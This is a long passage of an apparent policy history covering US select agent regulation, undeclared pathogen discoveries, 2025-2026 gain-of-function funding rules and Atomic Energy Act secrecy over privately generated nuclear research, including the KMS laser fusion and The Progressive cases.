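| Event | What the holder must do | 2024 figure |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation wants its first select agent | Register, pass an inspection and wait for a certificate | 7 approvals |
| A person needs access | Pass the FBI check and wait for approval | 4,210 approvals, including renewals |
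| A registered laboratory changes its agents, rooms or research | Apply for an amendment and wait for approval | 960 approvals |
| A laboratory plans a restricted experiment | Obtain approval for that experiment | 2 approvals |
| A laboratory wants to send an agent elsewhere | Obtain approval before shipping | 231 approvals |
| Someone steals, loses or releases an agent | Notify the program immediately | No thefts, 9 losses, 273 releases |
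| A laboratory identifies an agent in a diagnostic sample | Notify the program, then register, transfer or destroy the agent | 1,484 reports |

The transfer rules grew directly out of the 1996 law. The recipient must be registered for the agent and must report its arrival within two business days. If a package is more than 48 hours late, the recipient must tell the program at once. Harris's order would fail today, because a supplier could not ship plague bacteria to a customer without a certificate.

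A release includes a needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet, even if nobody falls ill. Registered laboratories reported 83 of the 273 releases in 2024. The other 190 came from unregistered organisations, where staff had usually handled a patient's or animal's sample on an open bench before they knew what it contained. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after a release, 876 were from unregistered organisations. None of the 945 became ill. The program does not inspect these organisations and learned of their releases only because the duty to report covers everyone.

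Losses are usually record-keeping errors, such as staff using or destroying a vial without updating the inventory. Eight of the nine losses in 2024 involved such errors, but the program still notified the FBI of all nine.

According to the program's report, no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003, and nobody in the general public has fallen ill. The program can exclude a weakened strain from its rules at a laboratory's request, and the record does not cover deaths from excluded strains. It therefore omits the death of Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago who died of plague in September 2009 after working with one. Scientists had thought the strain harmless to people because it could not take up iron properly, but Casadaban turned out to have an inherited disorder that overloads the body with iron, which may have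 let the bacteria grow.

### Inspections and penalties

The program conducted 196 inspections in 2024, when 230 organisations were registered. Most were verification visits, which focus on the parts of a registration where breaches are most likely. Inspectors can come without warning. The FDA has no comparable inspection routine for early drug trial sites.

Inspections slowed in the following year. The Federal Select Agent Program's summary of inspection reports for 2025 lists 164 final reports. The program sent 88 percent of them within its target of thirty business days, down from 100 percent in each of the previous three years. It attributed nearly all the late reports to a 43-day lapse in government funding that autumn. In two cases inspectors found a problem that required urgent action, and the program notified both laboratories within eight business days.

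When inspectors find serious breaches, the laboratory can choose to follow a corrective action plan, setting its own target dates while the program monitors its progress. Otherwise it has thirty days to fix the problems before it risks losing its registration. The program can suspend all or part of a registration when a breach endangers health or safety. It can also refer a laboratory to government investigators, who can seek a fine.

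The 2002 Act set maximum civil fines of $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and the government has since raised both for inflation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, or up to ten for anyone the law bars from access.

The program rarely uses its stronger enforcement powers. In 2024 it did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one organisation for a possible fine over its inventory and records. It has made between zero and seven referrals a year since 2015. USA Today reported in 2015 that the CDC had referred 79 laboratories since 2003 and that 19 of them had paid fines totalling more than $2.4 million. One university paid $1 million of that, so the other 18 paid an average of roughly $80,000.

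The 2024 report treats the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. That is plausible, given how often inspectors visit, but the figures would look the same if the program settled serious breaches informally. A registered laboratory also has a strong reason to cooperate besides avoiding fines, because losing its certificate would end its research on every agent it holds.

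The number of registered organisations fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024. Those that left in 2024 told the program they no longer needed the agents. Only 17 percent of the remaining organisations were commercial companies, and 36 percent were universities and colleges.

### How undeclared germs come to light

Inspections cannot find pathogens in unregistered buildings, so the program depends on people outside it to report them. Whistleblowers seldom come forward. The two departments' inspectors general run confidential systems for reporting concerns about select agents, which have received no more than five reports a year since 2015.

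More often the holder reports itself. APHIS's proposed rule of January 2024 counts at least 100 reports since 2003 from organisations that "discovered" a select agent they were not registered to possess. Some had no registration at all, and others were registered, but not for the agent they found. Many of the samples came from studies by scientists who had since left, and nobody had taken over responsibility for the freezer. Some samples were labelled with obsolete names for the germ, and others had been untouched since decades before the rules existed.

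That is about five discoveries a year, a minimum for undeclared possession because it leaves out vials that nobody has found.

The best-known example involved the government's own laboratories. In July 2014, staff clearing an FDA laboratory on the campus of the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a cold-storage room. Tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. An international agreement allows only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, to hold smallpox virus. The FDA had taken over the laboratory from the institutes in 1972, long before the select agent rules, and the vials had evidently come with it.

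A laboratory can also hold a select agent without knowing it. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland discovered that it could grow anthrax bacteria from a sample that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had supplied as dead. The rules do not apply to killed germs, so Dugway had needed no approval to ship the sample, and the program had no warning that live anthrax was being sent. Dugway had shipped such samples for more than a decade, and investigators eventually traced suspect material to nearly 200 laboratories, including some in every state. The rules now exclude killed material only if the laboratory has used a validated method and tested that nothing survived.

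People who find an unregistered agent have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting a violation. Possession without registration has been illegal since 2003, even if the holder inherited the vial. The agencies already expected people to report discoveries, but many did so on the form for thefts, losses and releases, which was not suited to them. The 2024 proposal would amend the regulations to require immediate reporting and create a separate form, so that officials could learn how each discovery happened. It would not protect the person who reports from penalties.

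The CDC's final rule, published in December 2024, covered only the changes to the list. The agency left the discovery rule, along with other changes to how the program works, for a second regulation.

### Unreported infections at Texas A&M, 2006

In February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University helped to clean a chamber that researchers used to expose animals to airborne *Brucella*. She fell ill in the following weeks, and doctors diagnosed brucellosis that April. The university was registered, had been inspected and was clearly required to report the infection, but it did not tell the CDC.

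The Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin that campaigned against biological weapons, brought the episode to light. Its director, Edward Hammond, requested the university's biosafety records under the state's public records law. The university reported the infection to the CDC in April 2007, about a year after the diagnosis, while handling his request. The Sunshine Project then revealed that blood tests in 2006 showed three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, another select agent at the time. The university had not reported those exposures either. Routine CDC inspections had not uncovered either episode.

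The CDC then increased its scrutiny and, at the end of June 2007, suspended all of the university's work with select agents. Its inspectors found experiments that the program had not approved, vials missing from the *Brucella* inventory and people without clearance who had access to agents. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty in the program's history.

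The Texas university, like the University of Pennsylvania team in the Gelsinger trial, had registered its work and then failed to report what went wrong. In both cases the evidence was in the institution's own files, but in Texas it came out only after an outsider requested the records. A private company would not have had to answer that request, because state public records laws apply to public bodies.

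A laboratory would no longer have to report the same accident to the program, because the December 2024 rule removed the main *Brucella* species from the list. Since January 2025, health departments and workplace safety rules have covered laboratory infections with these species.

### The Reedley warehouse, 2022 to 2023

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people in laboratory coats, refrigerators, vials and about a thousand mice. The occupant, Prestige Biotech, sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. City and county officials returned with a warrant in March 2023. When CDC staff visited in May, they found labels for at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis and a malaria parasite.

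None of those three is a select agent. The CDC reported no evidence of any select agents at the site, so the program had no breach to pursue. In November 2023 a committee of the House of Representatives criticised that conclusion, objecting that the CDC had relied on the labels and refused to test the samples, and that local officials had seen a freezer labelled "Ebola". Ebola virus is a select agent. The city had destroyed the material by then, so it is no longer possible to determine whether the warehouse held undeclared select agents or only unregulated ones.

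Either way, the program could not have found the laboratory, because it inspects only registered addresses and Prestige Biotech had never applied for registration. No federal law required a private company to report that it kept the germs the CDC did identify. Harper found the laboratory by noticing a hose that violated the building code.

Federal prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the business, in October 2023 with selling misbranded test kits and lying to the FDA. As with Harris in 1995, the charges did not concern possession of the germs. At the end of January 2026, more than three years after Harper noticed the hose, police and FBI agents searched a house in Las Vegas that they linked to Zhu and removed more than a thousand samples for testing.

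### Private money and unlisted germs

The Reedley case exposed limits in both the program's list and the wider system of research oversight. The program's rules apply to anyone who holds a listed germ, including a private company that has never taken a federal grant. For unlisted germs, the main federal controls on dangerous experiments have been conditions of federal funding, which such a company would not have to meet.

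A list can also miss germs that scientists alter or create. The COVID-19 virus is not a select agent, although the hybrids that the CDC added to the list in 2021 are. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a study in which they put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of the virus. The hybrid killed eight of ten specially bred mice, fewer than the original strain did but more than Omicron. Because both parts came from the COVID-19 virus, the experiment fell outside the select agent rules. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded related work at the laboratory, learned of the experiment from media coverage and complained that the university had not told them. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to disclose them.

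A company can also pay for such work directly. Scientists at the University of Alberta announced in 2017 that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may no longer exist in nature, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Tonix, an American drug company, funded the project because it wanted a new smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not on the American list, so a private laboratory in the United States could have done the same work without registering with the select agent program or notifying it. Critics worried mainly that the method could help someone rebuild smallpox.

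President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a germ more harmful, for instance by helping it to spread or to resist treatment. Two days later NIH stopped accepting grant applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The law firm Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research* notes that the order also gave agencies 180 days to develop a strategy to "govern, limit and track" certain research done without federal money.

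The main result came fourteen months later, on 20 July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced a 2024 policy on risky research. It bans research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society, rather than relying on a list. The outcomes include making any biological agent more transmissible, helping it to evade immunity or detection, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one, a question the horsepox project would plainly raise.

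Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), an analysis for research institutions, describes the change as a move from a list to a broader framework based on risk. The new approach can cover pathogens that are still unknown, but its weakness is that it depends on judgement. An inspector can check whether a freezer contains *Yersinia pestis*, but deciding whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of making a virus more transmissible requires a prediction, and the scientist who wants to do the work is the first to make it.

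To check that judgement, the policy requires scientists who apply for federal money to state in writing whether their project could fall under the definition, and their institution must certify the answer. If the answer is yes, an independent federal panel reviews the project before funding, normally within ninety days. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers. A funded researcher whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that fail to recognise and report such a result can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

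The duties are much weaker for privately funded work, and they depend on where the work takes place. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must look for such research on its premises, even if a company pays for it, and report what it finds to its main federal funder once a year. The government could therefore learn of an experiment almost a year after it began, too late to object beforehand. An institution that receives no federal money has no duty to report. The policy "strongly" encourages it to adopt equivalent safeguards and warns that not doing so may affect its later eligibility for federal grants and contracts. This warning puts some pressure on a start-up that hopes for government contracts, but almost none on a company that relies on private investment.

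According to a footnote in the policy, stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at every American organisation would require further legislation. Under the policy, an interagency working group will "explore" regulatory and legislative options for privately funded research. The executive order's 180-day deadline for a strategy on private research had passed in November 2025.

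## Restricted Data: nuclear secrecy that applies without any filing

The Atomic Energy Act can restrict a researcher earlier than the drug or pathogen rules do, because it applies to ideas. A physicist who works out a new way to enrich uranium on paper may be breaking the law if she publishes it, even if she has never handled uranium or seen a government document. But the secrecy rule does not require her to tell the government about her discovery.

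### The 1946 Act

American physicists began to keep nuclear research secret before the government asked them to. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Leo Szilard and others held back fission papers from early 1940, and that June a committee of scientists began to review such papers before journals printed them. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied on heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. The Army took over the work in 1942 and imposed much stricter secrecy.

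After the war Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, would have left basic science free and let a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission restrict only "related technical information". The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes how senators abandoned that distinction. In early 1946 they learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. The Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, also warned them that the Espionage Act did not stop private people from passing on military information they had discovered themselves.

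The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), or using that material to produce power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could release without harming national security.

Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone produces it until the government releases it. Lawyers and officials call it "born secret" or "born classified", although the Atomic Energy Act uses neither phrase. Presidential orders govern most other government secrets, and under those orders information is not classified until an official decides that it should be.

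In 1946 it hardly mattered whether the definition covered private research, because the Act also gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that made it.

### Opening nuclear power to companies in 1954

By 1953 American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower asked Congress to allow it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private firms to run reactors under licence and to see some Restricted Data if they followed the Commission's security rules.

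The 1954 Act barely changed the definition of Restricted Data, which now covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The test for releasing data changed more. The 1946 Act had allowed release only if it would not "adversely affect" national security, while the 1954 Act allowed it if it would not create an "undue risk". Quist explains that the new wording left officials more room for judgement, and they then released a great deal of data.

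They could declassify whole subjects as well as single documents. In 1956 the Commission's general manager, K. E. Fields, told Congress that once the Commission had declassified a subject, later discoveries in it were unclassified from the start. A private researcher's position therefore depended on how well she knew what the Commission had released. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, complained in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what had been released, so outsiders dared to publish only old information.

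In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers, proposed reversing the presumption of secrecy. Atomic data would be "born free" unless it fell into categories that Congress had listed, such as weapons, or the Commission found a positive reason to keep it secret. In 1956 an expert panel recommended confining the born-secret rule to weapons. The Commission objected that this would give the military control over much nuclear information, and Congress left the definition of Restricted Data unchanged.

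### How "all data" came to include private ideas

The definition does not mention who produced the data. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark wrote to the Commission that there was "considerable indication" Congress had meant to cover private work too. He admitted that applying the law to private people would be difficult and suggested Congress could remove the doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission forwarded his letter to the congressional committee on atomic energy, which took no action.

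The question became urgent in 1960, when several companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Centrifuge plants could be small and easy to hide, so the technology might help other countries build bombs. The Commission's permit rules applied to companies that wanted its secret data, and its staff noticed that a company working without that data would escape control. In 1961 the Commission amended the rules to cover centrifuge developers whether or not they wanted the data.

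Three years later the staff drafted a broader rule, known as Part 26. It stated explicitly that Restricted Data included information produced by people who had never worked on a government atomic project, and it would have required a permit to pass such information on. This was the closest the Commission came to a notice rule for private ideas. A researcher could still have kept a discovery to herself, but she would have had to apply to officials before telling a colleague.

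Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, doubted in 1965 that the Act allowed this. He argued that controlling private citizens' ideas would have been a drastic step, and that Congress would have said so plainly if it had intended to control them. He pointed out that the sections the Commission relied on either stated a general policy or dealt with contractors and licence holders. Franklin Parks, a Commission lawyer, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit" but replied that Barrett had ignored the history. Parks argued that Congress had passed the 1946 Act to protect the secret of the bomb, and that its sections had to be read together with that purpose in mind.

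Neither man could cite a clear statement by Congress. The New York City Bar Association's explanation in 1967 was that legislators had not considered the problem, because important private research began only after Congress passed the 1954 Act. That seems more convincing than treating Congress's silence as consent.

The Justice Department eventually accepted the draft on condition that the Commission remove the references to criminal penalties. The Commission revised the draft several times but, after an inconclusive meeting in January 1969, never issued Part 26. It went back to negotiating contracts in which a company received no money but agreed to secrecy terms. This worked only if officials knew about the company and the company was willing to sign.

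### Why a private inventor may be bound without telling anyone

Energy Department witnesses told Congress in 1980 that no statute banned the mere possession of Restricted Data. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the government could not punish private citizens for having such data or require people who thought they might have it to submit it for clearance.

Quist agrees that the Act does not forbid anyone to create Restricted Data, only to pass it to someone who is not authorised to receive it. He adds that a person could in theory create Restricted Data and then lose the right to keep it because they lack a security clearance, which is hard to reconcile with the department's testimony.

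A physicist who locks her notes in a drawer complies with the secrecy rule, and the government might not learn of her discovery for decades.

### The duties that do give notice

Section 151(c) of the Act, at 42 U.S.C. 2181(c), requires anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to send the government a complete description of it. The description is due within 180 days of when the inventor discovers, or has reason to believe, that the invention is useful for one of those purposes. Inventors who apply for a patent on the invention within that time do not have to send the description. The 1954 Act originally allowed 90 days, and Congress later extended the deadline.

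This duty is much weaker than the FDA's notice. The report is due after the discovery, so the government has no chance to review the work beforehand, and the inventor can keep working in the meantime. The duty also depends on the inventor recognising the invention's use. It covers less than the definition of Restricted Data, because someone who works out from published sources how an existing bomb functions has assembled data that fits the definition but has arguably invented nothing.

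The patent office must tell the Energy Department about patent applications in the nuclear field, so applying for a patent also alerts the government. The department can then ask for a secrecy order, which stops the inventor from publishing and holds back the patent. In 1980 it was sponsoring 76 such orders on privately owned applications, all of which contained Restricted Data. Orders of this kind had lasted eleven years on average. The House Committee on Government Operations doubted that inventors had a real choice between applying for a patent and filing a report, since a report could also lead to a ruling that the invention contained Restricted Data.

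Patents give inventors a commercial reason to report their work to the government, much as the hope of marketing approval does for drug companies. The Act allows patents on enrichment methods and ship reactors, for example, but not on inventions useful only in an atomic weapon. The most dangerous inventions therefore lack this incentive, although inventors must still report them.

Licences for nuclear material give the government earlier warning. A company generally needs a licence before it can possess plutonium or enriched uranium, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over civilian licensing in 1975, can refuse one or attach conditions. Like a select agent certificate, the licence covers physical material that inspectors can count, so it does not apply to calculations, computer simulations or designs on paper.

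Access permits, which the Atomic Energy Commission introduced in April 1955, give the government a record of which companies are working with its secrets. A permit holder can see Restricted Data that has civilian uses if its staff obtain security clearances. But a company that relies on its own research, as the centrifuge developers of 1960 did, does not need to ask for the government's data.

### Who decides that private data is secret

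The Energy Department inherited control of Restricted Data in 1977 and published its first regulations on how to classify and release it in 1998. In an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Privately generated restricted data* (10 CFR 1045.21) set out the procedure for classifying information produced without a government contract. Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary could classify it, and had to do so personally and in writing. The department then had to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, worded to protect both national security and the private party's interests. A Secretary first used the power in June 2001, for a laser method of separating isotopes.

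The procedure protects private researchers, since no junior official can declare their work secret. But it is hard to reconcile with the born-secret reading. If the Act makes private data secret from the moment they exist, the Secretary's signature should add nothing. Quist raises a similar objection to another part of the 1998 regulations, which told officials not to classify information if there was significant doubt about the need. In his view, the Act itself classifies Restricted Data, and officials can only decide whether information fits the definition and whether to release it.

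The researcher's position is unclear before the Secretary decides. Under the Commission's old reading, she is already bound, but under the 1998 procedure she could reasonably argue that nobody has classified her work yet.

Unlike an FDA filing, the notice goes from the government to the public. The rule did not oblige researchers to inform the government, so the Secretary could classify only what had already reached the department by some other route. Publishing a notice also suggests to foreign governments that a line of research is worth pursuing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on fission. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb.

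### Criminal, civil and court powers

The Act's heaviest penalties are for disclosing Restricted Data, and they depend on what the person intended or had reason to believe. The maximum penalties below were in force in 1980, and Congress has since raised the fines.

| Power | Whom it reaches | What the government must show | Maximum in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution for harmful disclosure | Anyone who has Restricted Data, lawfully or not | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $20,000 fine |
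| Prosecution for reckless disclosure | Anyone who has Restricted Data, lawfully or not | Reason to believe that someone will use the data in that way | 10 years and a $10,000 fine |
| Prosecution of insiders | Present and former officials, soldiers, contractors and licence holders | That they knowingly gave the data to an unauthorised person | A $2,500 fine |
| Injunction | Anyone | That the person has broken the Act or is about to | A court order to stop |

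A separate section punishes wilful breaches of provisions that carry no penalty of their own. Its wording appears to cover deliberately failing to report an invention under section 151(c).

Civil fines apply to fewer people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine those who break its licensing rules, and since 1999 the Energy Department has been able to fine its contractors for breaking its rules on protecting secrets. Neither power covers a private inventor who has no contract and needs no licence.

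Prosecuting such a person for disclosure would be difficult. Representative Paul McCloskey, a Republican on the House committee, reported that the Justice Department and the FBI had little hope of convicting private citizens, because a jury would have to agree unanimously on what the defendant intended or had reason to believe. At a 1980 hearing, McCloskey suggested that the threat of using the law mattered more than the law itself, and Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, replied that this "may very well be true".

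The remaining option is an injunction, which can stop a disclosure before it happens, but officials can ask for one only if they know that somebody is about to publish.

### The constitutional doubt and the 1980 House report

An order not to publish is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional under the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Byron White voted against the government partly because Congress had not expressly authorised such an order. The Atomic Energy Act does authorise injunctions, so the government can argue that Congress has already weighed the danger. Critics reply that Justice White also wanted any authorisation to be "appropriately limited", and that a ban covering "all data" in a field is too broad to meet that condition.

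In 1967, the New York City Bar Association called the proposed Part 26 an unconstitutional restriction on speech and argued that its criminal penalties would violate the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Other commenters found the wording too vague. Harold Green, a law professor who had worked for the Commission, accepted that the Act covered private data but doubted that this was constitutional. The only court to rule on the matter sided with the government in 1979, when a district judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. A newspaper published similar information before an appeals court could decide.

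The House committee took up the question the following year. It made formal findings on secrecy orders for inventions, a separate system that overlaps with Restricted Data. It found that Congress had never given a reason for the orders in peacetime, that no court had reviewed whether any order was justified, and that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders requested by the armed services' patent board.

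The committee made no formal findings on Restricted Data because it had not yet received the documents the court had just unsealed from the 1979 case. But it said its inquiry cast doubt on the fitness and fairness of classification practices. It also warned that the Energy Department might be left with a "virtually unenforceable" Act if the Justice Department prosecuted nobody. The Justice Department had announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute.

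The Energy Department disagreed, telling the committee that the born-secret rule was as vital against terrorists and the spread of nuclear weapons as it had been after the Second World War, and that a major overhaul could backfire. McCloskey proposed a bill that would have removed lawfully published data, and anything derived from it, from the definition. It would also have required prosecutors to prove that a private citizen specifically intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Congress did not adopt the change, and the definition still begins with "all data".

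## How the government learned of private nuclear research

The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule required no filing, and the deadline for separately reporting nuclear inventions came months after the discovery. Officials therefore had to learn of private work in some other way before they could restrict it. They did so in four cases between 1960 and 2001, with very different results.

### Gas centrifuges in the 1960s

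In 1960 several American companies approached the Atomic Energy Commission about starting research on the gas centrifuge, so the Commission learned of their plans before most of the work began. They had good reason to ask, because the Commission held secret data on the machines.

Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, described what followed in a study that the House Committee on Government Operations printed with its 1980 report. The Commission feared that centrifuges would spread the bomb. But private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and the United States aimed to win the world market in nuclear technology, so refusing American firms access to secret data would have put them at a disadvantage. The Commission therefore offered access permits. In return for the data, a company had to share all its technical results with the Commission and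 license its inventions for government use in exchange for royalties.

The staff proposed extending these terms to companies that did not want the data. They admitted that this was an exception, because under the existing permit rules the Commission neither took companies' proprietary information nor received reports on their private work. After the Commission published the proposal in December 1960, some companies questioned why their research needed to be classified and why the Commission should have rights to their results. The Commission kept the terms, and the rule took effect on 20 April 1961, ten months after the Commission first agreed to issue centrifuge permits.

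The companies could go on working, but the Commission could see their results and was now competing with them. By 1964 its contractors were so far ahead of the modest private efforts that the staff wanted to stop sharing data with the companies. Under this plan the companies could have continued alone, subject to Part 26, the stricter draft rule on private secrets that the Commission never issued. The staff also considered forbidding any private person to pass on or receive secret centrifuge data, but rejected the idea because it would have forced a decision on whether the government was taking people's property without compensation.

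The 1964 plan shows a weakness in relying on companies to come forward. These companies had approached the Commission partly to get its data, and the staff proposed to take that benefit away. A company that foresaw this would have had less reason to approach it.

Officials also knew that the permits did not cover all private work. By the autumn of 1963 the classification staff had noticed that a few companies had contracts abroad to develop nuclear devices in areas outside the permit rules. Others were developing products for non-nuclear uses that could also help someone produce bomb material. Many of the scientists and engineers involved had worked on the Commission's secret projects, which gave officials some idea of where to look.

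### KMS Industries and laser fusion, from 1969

Keith Brueckner was a theoretical physicist at the University of California, San Diego. In 1953, as a consultant at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, he had learned how a hydrogen bomb works. X-rays from a fission explosion squeeze the fusion fuel until it ignites. In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission sent him to a conference in Novosibirsk on new ways to achieve fusion. He came back interested in lasers, which French, Italian and Soviet researchers were using to heat fusion fuel.

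Brueckner then simulated a laser beam striking a small sphere of deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily. He said he expected the beam to heat the sphere and was surprised when the simulated sphere imploded and released a large burst of neutrons, a sign of fusion. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), the historian Alex Wellerstein pressed him on how a calculation meant to study heating could have produced this result. Brueckner acknowledged that he knew about the bomb's method at the time, but said he was not thinking of it.

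The result mattered because compression makes fusion much easier. In *Laser Fusion*, a memoir of the government's own programme at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Ray Kidder (2006) explains that the minimum laser energy needed to ignite the fuel falls with the square of the fuel's density, so fuel at ten times the density needs a hundredth of the energy. But compression was also the part of the idea closest to the design of the hydrogen bomb.

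The project began with public money, but accounts differ on which agency paid for the early calculations. Brueckner remembered a grant from the Commission. According to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which reports a lecture by Wellerstein, the Commission was not interested and the Defense Department paid. Brueckner could not take his classified contract to the university, so he turned to KMS Industries, a Michigan company for which he already consulted. Its head, Keeve "Kip" Siegel, was a former physics professor who liked risky ventures.

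In October 1969, Brueckner told the Commission that he thought he had worked out how to make laser fusion succeed. Officials ordered him to stop because the work was secret.

In Brueckner's later account, the Commission's director of classification advised him to apply for patents to protect his position. Security officials then told him to stop, he and Siegel put their case to the commissioners, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, decided to let KMS go ahead. Brueckner thought the Commission had been strict but fair and had delayed the company by only a few months.

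Scienceline gives a much harsher account. Officials suspected Brueckner of trying to profit from what he had learned as a government contractor. When he and Siegel persisted, officials threatened Brueckner with jail for allegedly possessing nuclear weapons technology. Siegel complained to newspapers that the government was silencing his company.

The harsher account is probably closer to the mood of the time, because Brueckner was speaking almost forty years later and Wellerstein noted that the letters from the period give a different impression. Siegel wrote to Seaborg in November 1969 and again in January 1970, and the Commission's staff produced a paper on the research in April 1970, so the dispute seems to have taken at least half a year to settle.

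The Commission had shelved Part 26 in January 1969 and had no other regulation that clearly covered KMS, so it relied on a no-cost secrecy contract. Physics Today's *AEC opens up on laser fusion implosion concept* reported in August 1972 that KMS was doing classified research without the Commission's money and hoped to spend $50 million over four years. Wellerstein found signs in Brueckner's papers that the project was limited to American citizens who had not worked on earlier military laser projects. Brueckner did not remember either condition.

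Brueckner told the Commission about his work nine months before he applied for a patent on his fuel pellets in July 1970, so the application did not alert officials, but it gave them another means of control. The patent office imposed a secrecy order that October and lifted it in October 1974. Its examiners then refused the patent on the ground that the pellets were an atomic weapon. In June 1980 a court overturned the refusal because the pellets had uses other than weapons. The Energy Department had argued on Brueckner's side. He received the patent in October 1981.

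Officials had recognised the idea at once because the government already had it. John Nuckolls had calculated laser-driven implosions at Livermore in 1961, and Kidder had led a laser-fusion project there since 1962. A Los Alamos physicist accused Brueckner of stealing the idea. Brueckner said he had not known of any earlier work, and in 2008 he still wondered whether the laboratories had really done it. But according to Kidder's memoir, Livermore's director wrote to Brueckner, then in charge of research at a defence institute, in May 1962, describing the laboratory's interest in high-power lasers and asking for his help. The letter gave Brueckner reason to know that Livermore wanted powerful lasers, but it does not prove that he knew about the compression idea.

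Even inside the government, people disagreed about what to keep secret. In a May 1971 letter, now in a file of the Atomic Energy Commission (1971), Livermore reported a "wide diversity of opinion" on how to classify laser fusion. But most people at the laboratory agreed that the lasers were a separate matter from the pellets and the method of imploding them.

The Commission began to release the idea later that year. Kidder attributes this to the Soviet physicist Nikolai Basov, who told a conference in England in September 1971 that lasers could compress fuel by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A Commission official then described the concept to Congress in November. Scienceline presents a further release in May 1972 as the government's answer to Siegel's press campaign, and Inverse, an online magazine, links the declassification of Nuckolls's work to Brueckner's patent filings. These explanations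 are compatible, since Basov's talk could explain the first release and pressure from KMS the later one. A footnote in the House report says the Commission did not classify the implosion idea until 1972, but "classify" is probably a slip for "declassify", because the patent office had put Brueckner's application under secrecy two years earlier.

The release hurt KMS more than the order to stop had. In September 1972 Nuckolls and his colleagues published the method in the journal *Nature*, which opened the field to competitors while the company's patents were still held up. Brueckner had no warning and was upset, though he told Wellerstein that he could not blame Nuckolls or the Commission.

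In May 1974 KMS announced that it had briefly produced fusion with a laser, and Time reported the announcement and the company's description of it as a "definitive step". But Brueckner had hoped to ignite the fuel with about a kilojoule of laser energy, an estimate that turned out to be a thousand times too low. He left the company that year. Siegel suffered a fatal stroke in 1975 while asking a congressional committee for support. Secrecy delayed KMS and lost it its head start, but the company could not have built a power plant with 1970s lasers even without secrecy.

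### The Progressive's hydrogen-bomb article, 1979

*The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, sold about 40,000 copies. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. They wanted to show that officials used the mystery around the hydrogen bomb to keep the public out of decisions about it. Morland spent six months reading, visiting weapons factories and interviewing Energy Department officials, so the department had dealt with him long before it learned what he planned to publish.

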